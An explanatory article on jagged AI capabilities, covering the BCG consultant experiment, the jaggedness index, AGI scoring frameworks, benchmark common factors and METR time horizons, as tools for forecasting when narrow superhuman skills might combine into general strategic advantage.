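# Jagged AI capabilities and how to forecast when narrow superhuman skills combine

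## What are jagged capabilities, and what does it mean for them to combine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are better than the best people at some kinds of work and worse than ordinary professionals at others. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a machine-made proof that settles a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models did everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI to the standard the group expects of its employees.

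Researchers call abilities spread in this way jagged. *Jaggedness* is the degree to which a system's strengths and weaknesses are spread differently from those of people. People are uneven too, so in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a model as smooth if its highs and lows fall where people's do.

An AI system that could only prove theorems would be unable to compete with people in most areas. If it could also plan, persuade, trade and defend its own computers, it could compete in many more, even if it remained clumsy at much else. Forecasters want to know when separate strengths like these combine into something that people and institutions cannot match, but they first need to define what it means for strengths to combine.

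### Where the word comes from

The term dates from a 2023 experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of a September 2023 working paper, describes the experiment. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and some training in writing instructions for it.

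About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe. Their 18 tasks ranged from listing ideas for a neglected market to drafting a press release, and the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do useful work of this kind from plain instructions. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know which group had written each answer gave average scores of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without GPT-4, 5.7 to those with it, and 5.9 to those who also had the training. Consultants with weaker baseline performance gained the most.

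The other 373 consultants advised an imaginary chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked sufficient by itself and interview notes with details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given all of this material. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of the consultants working alone, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the consultants working alone. Graders who had not seen the correct answer nonetheless rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

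Both assignments resembled the consultants' normal work, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed them to be about equally complex. The researchers called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier." Among tasks that seem equally hard to a person, AI can do some reliably but not others, and people can't tell which from how the tasks look.

The 19-point figure has been widely cited and is easy to overinterpret. It comes from a single task designed to defeat GPT-4, so it shows that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how common they were. It also measures the performance of consultants with access to GPT-4, some of whom relied on it too heavily, rather than that of GPT-4 alone. The frontier has also moved a long way since then.

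Current jaggedness is harder to pin down. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's newest public model before its release. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's published criticism, covered all 35 major works on the syllabus and built a website in which Mollick could find no major errors. But the first version was joyless, a later one turned the course into a children's game, and the notes on rhythm and word choice ignored what Auden had written about the same poems. The model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but had noticed none of them unprompted. These faults are very different from choosing the wrong brand from a spreadsheet, though this is one user's experience, and Mollick is unsure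 how much of it reflects differences of taste or vague instructions.

Researchers noticed this pattern long before anyone called it "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but almost impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation for this contrast, known as *Moravec's paradox*, is that seeing and walking evolved over millions of years, so they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

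Current training methods also contribute to jaggedness. Toner points out in the 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked quickly, as in mathematics and programming, and poorly where results take years to judge, as in business strategy. Some work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A model can read an entire code base because it is text, but working out how to get a grant through a university's finance office depends partly on outdated guidance and partly on knowing whom to call.

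### Peaks, floors and strategic advantage

A *capability profile* is a system's scores across a chosen set of skills, each compared with a human baseline. A *peak* is a skill far above the rest of the profile, and the *floor* is the lowest score in it. A *narrow superhuman skill* is performance above the best people in one bounded kind of task. A chess program has one such skill, and its floor is zero on any set that includes other skills, because it can do nothing else. The floor therefore depends on which skills are in the set, and adding one that the system lacks lowers the floor even though the system has not changed.

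An AI system could be very uneven and still better than people at everything, in which case its unevenness would matter little. *The Shape of AI*, an earlier essay by Mollick, attributes roughly this expectation to the writer Tomas Pueyo: human ability is more or less fixed and AI ability is growing quickly, so even AI's weakest skills will eventually pass the human level. Mollick agrees that AI is uneven today but doubts that all its weak skills will catch up. For example, language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do, and their ability to do so could stay below the human level however much their strongest skills improve.

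*General strategic advantage* is the ability to outcompete people and institutions across many kinds of contest. The advantage is relative, so even a very capable system has none if its rivals are equally capable. Institutions are harder to beat than individuals because they combine people with different strengths. A firm doesn't need one employee who can draft a contract, design a bridge and win over a customer, and an AI system could beat each of those specialists separately but still lose to the firm as a whole.

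The capabilities must cover many contests because rivals can choose how to compete. A company that cannot match a machine at trading can sue the machine's owner, lobby for a new rule or hire away the owner's engineers. A single skill, however strong, is therefore fairly easy to get around. People disagree about which contests belong on the list, and the best-known starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of "superpowers".

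### Three senses of "combine"

In the simplest sense, skills combine when one model has all of them. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, and there seem to be no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the key colours and read the joystick, and then designed and wrote six games that suited such a limited device. The task required reverse engineering, programming and some sense of what is fun, and the model did all of it without handing any part over.

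Skills can also combine in a system that calls on several models, tools or people. *The Shape of AI* describes how Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro joins an image model to a language model that looks up facts and directs the drawing, so neither model needs the other's skills. A calculator, a search engine or a person the system pays to visit a building can also supply a missing skill. This is why Morris and colleagues separate the jaggedness of a model by itself from that of the whole system around it. A system's weakest skill can improve suddenly, without progress in any model, because someone has connected a missing part. The new difficulty is identifying which part a job needs and passing the work to it without losing important information.

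A group of agents can also divide the work. An agent is a model that acts towards a goal over many steps, using tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. More agents can work faster, search more widely and check each other's work, so a skill that is unreliable in one agent can become dependable when another reviews it. But adding agents doesn't supply a missing skill if they all run on the same model, because they all have the same gap. Fable 5.2 had critic agents go over every word of the Auden course, but Mollick still had to point out that the result was dull.

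A weak benchmark score is reassuring if only a single all-round model could gain a general advantage, but less so if models can be combined, because another model on the market may already cover the weakness. It seems safer for a forecaster to check for such a model, since a combined system could win a real contest that none of its models could win alone.

### Measuring who outcompetes whom

Claims about outcompeting need a unit, and chess supplies one. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, is

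E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have *d* = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. Suppose a chess program is rated 3,600 and its human opponent 2,800. Then *d* is 800, the exponent is −2, and E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the person can expect about one point, which might be a single win or two draws. Each further 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten.

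After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. If K is 20, the program in the example gains 0.2 points for beating the person and loses 19.8 if the person wins. Ratings are comparable only among players linked by games against one another or against common opponents.

An Elo rating also puts strength on a single scale, which implies that anyone who usually beats the stronger of two players will beat the weaker one even more often. This doesn't hold in rock, paper, scissors or in much of politics. A chess rating also carries no information about skill at poker or litigation. To have a general strategic advantage, a system would need to lead in many separate ratings, one for each kind of contest.

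### A question that can turn out true or false

"Will AI gain a general strategic advantage?" is too loose to forecast, because two people could watch the same events and give opposite answers. A version that a judge could settle runs as follows:

> Will any AI system that exists on 31 December 2030 score at least 0.75 against leading human organisations in at least eight of ten kinds of contest, and at least 0.5 in the rest?

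An independent panel publishes the ten kinds of contest, and how each is scored, before testing begins. The same system enters all ten without being retrained between them. It may be a single model, a combination of models and tools, or a group of agents. Both sides get the same money and time. The system may hire people, as any firm may, but no person chooses its strategy or corrects its work. Each kind of contest runs at least 40 times. Where draws are impossible, a system no better than its opponents would reach the required 30 wins out of 40 only about once in a thousand attempts. If nobody stages the contests, the question is void.

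The thresholds are matters of judgement. A score of 0.75 corresponds to an Elo lead of about 191 points, which is a clear advantage but much smaller than the 800-point gap in the chess example. Anyone who takes strategic advantage to mean near-certain victory would need a higher threshold. The remaining contests require a score of at least 0.5, which is parity, because a rival would otherwise target the weakest area.

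It is hard to decide which AI the human organisations should be allowed to use. If they could use the system they were competing against, they could copy its decisions and hold it to about 0.5 in most contests, so the answer would be no however capable the system was. Banning AI altogether would pit the system against a kind of organisation that has largely ceased to exist. A workable compromise is to allow any AI product on public sale at the end of 2026. A yes would then show an advantage only over organisations equipped as they are now, and the real organisations of 2030 will have better tools.

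## How is a model's unevenness measured?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 88% on a mathematics exam and 41% on a set of visual puzzles. This gap may not mean the model is uneven, because the puzzles might be harder for everyone. Morris and colleagues therefore compare each score with people's scores on the same test. They then reduce the whole capability profile to one number, the *jaggedness index*.

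### The jaggedness index

Researchers first choose a set of skills to test. They could use cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists have long studied and which make a short list, but a model that scores well on memory may still do badly at practical work that needs it. Practical skills such as coding are easier to interpret, but the European Commission's catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, too many to test. Morris and colleagues also consider a list based on what people use AI for, which would interest policymakers but become outdated quickly.

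Each score then becomes a *z-score*, its distance from the human average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. A z-score of 1 beats about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. On a task that no human can do, everyone scores zero, so σ is zero and the formula breaks down. An enormous z-score on one skill could also swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore set a limit C, which is 3 in their example. Any z-score above C counts as C, and any below −C counts as −C:

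z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores:

J = √( Σ(z′ − m)² / N )

where N is the number of skills and m is the average of the clipped scores. J is 0 if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every skill. It cannot exceed C. The change from one model generation to the next, ΔJ, is the new J minus the old one.

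The mathematics exam in the example is the 2025 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American school students. People average 6.24 on it, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. People average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so the model's 41% gives a z-score of −1.02. With only two skills, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

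| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles. ΔJ is about −0.6, so by this measure Google's models became less uneven. Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration and leave measuring fuller profiles to future work.

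### How far to trust it

Capping scores at the limit C hides how far a model's best skills exceed it. Suppose a model is 5 standard deviations above people on one skill and 1 above on another. With C at 3, the clipped scores are 3 and 1, and J is 1. If the next model reaches 12 and 2, the real gap grows from 4 to 10, but the clipped scores are 3 and 2, and J falls to 0.5. Once every skill passes the limit, J is zero, however much the skills differ. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people. That would give the limit a clear meaning, but J would still omit differences above it, which matter most to anyone interested in superhuman skills.

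Each test's maximum score limits the z-score a model can get. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a J of about 0.47, purely because people vary by different amounts on the two tests.

The choice of human sample matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues compare the mathematics score with people who sit the AIME, whom they treat as experts, but compare the puzzle score with an average sample. Suppose they had instead given the AIME to ordinary adults, who averaged 1 correct answer out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1 (these figures are invented, but probably fair). Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would reach the limit of 3, and its J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.01 without any change in the model.

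Adding a skill can reverse the trend. If both Gemini models scored −3 on a third skill, J would be 2.05 for the older model and 2.19 for the newer one, so Google's models would appear to be getting more jagged. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J may be an early warning of safety problems, but using J this way requires fixing the list of skills in advance, because J depends so heavily on which skills are included.

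J also doesn't distinguish peaks from gaps. A model that matches people on nine skills and is 3 standard deviations above them on the tenth has a J of 0.9, and J would be the same if the model were 3 standard deviations below them on the tenth. The first model is an all-rounder with one superhuman skill, while the second might need only a single tool or colleague to make up for its weakness. A forecaster who wants to know whether skills will combine therefore needs the model's score on each skill.

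### Ten domains of human ability

The best-known attempt to draw such a profile is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of cognitive ability. To test for this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper takes ten domains from the theory and assigns each 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

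There is no fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task, and anyone can pose examples and grade the answers. A reasoning task might be to plan a 14-day trip through three cities, given which of them have direct flights and when a friend is free. For memory storage, the tester might ask what the model discussed with someone yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

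| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score doubled in two years, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. This makes the profile useful for finding gaps, but it is much less useful for finding peaks because the maximum score is set at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems could not score higher.

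The total depends heavily on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything between sessions loses only ten points, although most people would hesitate to call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection, warning that a system could score 90 and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the models under other averaging rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that although the psychological theory is independent of AI, Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests and where to set the pass mark.

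Another dispute is whether to count workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of breadth, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That is a fair reason to exclude workarounds when testing the model by itself. But anyone competing against the AI would face the whole system, including its workarounds, so a memory score of zero may overstate the weakness.

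Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning also can't be used to calculate whether it will solve a particular new problem. Google DeepMind has since begun a similar project. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out their own ten cognitive faculties and a procedure for comparing AI systems with people, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, launched a public contest to build the tests.

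### Rating what a question demands

A single score per skill also hides unevenness within the skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. To predict individual answers, we need to describe the question as well as the model.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe models and questions on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and awareness of what one doesn't know. Each rubric runs from 0, for a question that doesn't require the ability, to 5 or more. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus reached by five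 people who rated a sample of the questions.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the questions on which that demand was the highest or tied for highest, and plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's *ability* is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of very hard questions would lower the model's average score but not its ability, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

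Comparing a model's abilities with the demands of each question can separate real unevenness from differences in difficulty. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, and the same middling ability accounts for both scores. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning all lie between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 or less in each, whereas the olympiad problems require around 4 and sometimes 5.

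Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict success. For each of the 15 models, they trained a simple statistical forecaster using only each question's demand ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly was given a better chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average across models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 when an entire benchmark was left out. A language model trained to forecast from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and lower still on new benchmarks.

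Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy of forecasts on new tasks as about 88%. This figure seems to come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which applies to familiar tasks and is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

The 0.75 score is probably the best guide to how well this method would forecast a contest that nobody has staged before, and it may be too high. In the preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, the strongest in the sample. They attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, because a forecaster cannot learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. The most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now two years old, so today's models would need even harder questions. The scales also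 cover only text, and none of the questions resembles running a business for a month.

### Matching models to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues brought the method closer to real work. They rated 19,535 benchmark questions for the abilities required and merged abilities that the same questions tended to need, leaving eight. They estimated the ability profiles of six Google and OpenAI models from each model's right and wrong answers.

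Prunty and colleagues asked workers what their jobs required, because rating every task in every job in the same way would have been impractical. Each of the 410 workers picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points.

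Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport. This is less impressive because workers gave most activities similar weights, with planning, memory and language near the top for almost all of them. Any model strong in those abilities would therefore do well on nearly every activity.

To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 models with known profiles and tried to recover the profiles from the models' answers. The estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true one. But they generated the answers with the same equations they used to recover the profiles, so the test could not show whether real models follow those equations. They also did not compare the method's scores with performance in actual jobs. The scores rank models by how well they seem to fit an activity, but do not estimate the probability that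 a model will succeed at it.

The six profiles had much the same shape. The models were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about causes and the uses of objects, and keeping track of things out of sight. If other models share this pattern, combining models will help less than one might hope, because they will tend to have the same weaknesses. Six models from two companies, tested on text and without tools, are weak evidence for this. The pattern may also partly result from the rubrics, since level 4 is not meant to be equally hard for every ability. Giving the same questions to people would show how much, and Prunty and colleagues propose to extend their profiles to human workers.

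## Do AI skills improve together or one at a time?

If AI skills improve together, a forecaster can measure a few of them well and estimate the rest. This doesn't work if developers have to build each skill separately, because a jump in mathematics would then be a poor guide to progress in negotiation or driving. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which supports the idea that skills improve together, but less strongly than it appears to.

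### A common factor in benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

To look for such a factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They usually rescale each column so that its average across models is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. *Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and if all its weights are positive, it can serve as a measure of general ability. The second component captures as much as possible of what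 remains, and so on. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With eight benchmarks, the share is 12.5% if they are unrelated and 82.5% if r is 0.8.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third was mostly programming. Within each family, the first component rose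 roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from much weaker models' scores on simple benchmarks. These results predate most of the training methods behind today's best models.

The most widely used descendant of this work is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

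score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Because easy and hard benchmarks are on the same scale, the index can compare models released years apart, even after the older tests have become too easy to separate them. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

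Models that rank high on one of the index's benchmarks tend to rank high on the others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this correlation arises only because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so two benchmarks that cover both years will correlate even if they test unrelated skills.

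### What the common factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the index for anything beyond general ability. The first component, general ability, captured about half of the variation. This is less than the 80% found in 2024, but the two figures come from different models and benchmarks, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. A second component was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Models scored high on it if they did well at office tasks and operating a computer but poorly at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

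Claude is probably weaker at mathematics than at software because Anthropic put more effort into agents that write code. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the weakness was smaller in two of the newer models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics scores were within one point of their general index. Claude kept its lead in software as this gap narrowed.

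Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Claudiness is modest evidence for the contingent world. The difference matters for forecasts because, in a contingent world, a skill that no developer pays to improve could stay weak while the index keeps rising.

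Krakauer argues that the common factor is already weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among models released since September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But this later group has only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60%, so the drop may only reflect the small sample. Krakauer calls the results provisional for this reason.

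A model's skills can be uneven even when those skills are perfectly correlated across models. Suppose three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics, and 3, 2 and 1 below them at driving. The two skills have a correlation of 1, and a single component explains all the variation. But each model is 4 standard deviations better at mathematics than at driving, and the jaggedness index is the same for all three. Correlation depends on whether models keep the same order from test to test. It doesn't measure how far each skill is from the human level, because researchers remove that information when they rescale each column of scores.

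*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) confirmed a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, meaning that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. It also found uneven skills when ten recent models took some classic psychological tests. In one, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version shown as images, though they relied on memory alone and found it hard to remember where they had looked. Several models could see the full history of their moves but struggled to use it in picture form, and scored close to zero. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one comparison when the researchers added a text description containing no new information.

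Epoch scales its separate indexes for mathematics and software to the level of its general index. They therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics compared with other models, but not whether AI is advancing faster in mathematics than in software, or in which of the two it is ahead of people. Comparing progress in the two fields requires a unit that means the same thing in both.

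### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as such a unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a stated success rate. It describes how difficult the tasks are, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits this curve:

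p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would have about a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 24 minutes.

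A model's time horizon averages over very uneven performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To compare fields, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reused nine existing benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software:

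| Domain, as of 2025 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla), measured by a different method | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Length barely predicts difficulty | Not meaningful |

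Every domain with a usable trend was improving at least exponentially, but from very different levels. METR put computer use about two years behind the leading group. Its time horizon was 50 times shorter, so at one doubling every four months, it would take about 23 months (5.6 doublings) to get to where the leaders already were. If both skills keep doubling at the same rate, the weaker one eventually passes any fixed human level but remains 50 times behind the stronger one. Driving was improving more slowly. At those rates, the ratio of the software horizon to the driving horizon would double about every five months.

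These estimates are rough because several benchmarks had no measured human times and METR had to assume a value of β for computer use. The benchmarks also mostly left out skills central to management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In addition, equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, it could catch up faster than the simple calculation implies.

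The latest time horizons for software tasks are long but very uncertain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

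METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than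 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons on everyday work appear to be much shorter than those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark measurements may still be right, since real work is messier than METR's tasks, but a forecaster who applied them to ordinary jobs could be off by that much.

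### Why mathematics and code came first

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the approaches that score well more likely. A computer can mark a mathematics answer or test a program in seconds at almost no cost, so developers can repeat the cycle millions of times. A choice of research direction is harder to score because it produces only one result, which luck or a colleague's work may explain. Developers can ask people to grade such choices, but that is slow, and experts may disagree.

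Tasks that a computer can mark are also good for training and easy to use as benchmarks, so benchmarks over-represent the skills that are easiest to train. For this reason, METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. The common factor may therefore partly reflect how fast checkable skills improve together, and strong general scores are much weaker evidence about skills that a computer can't mark.

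### Will the gaps last?

Toner expects some of the unevenness to persist even if AI eventually surpasses people at most things. Besides checking and missing context, Toner names opponents as a cause. A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed, but a customer-service agent or a military system faces people trying to trick it. Physical work is another cause, and the line between physical and mental work is blurry. An event planner can do most of the job from a laptop, but will probably do it worse without walking through the venue.

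The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but language models can fail when a familiar problem changes slightly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell also warns that models may have seen test questions during training, or may be right for the wrong reasons. One network learned to call skin lesions malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Most jobs also require people to connect tasks and adapt to surprises, so separate task scores can't show whether a machine could do the job.

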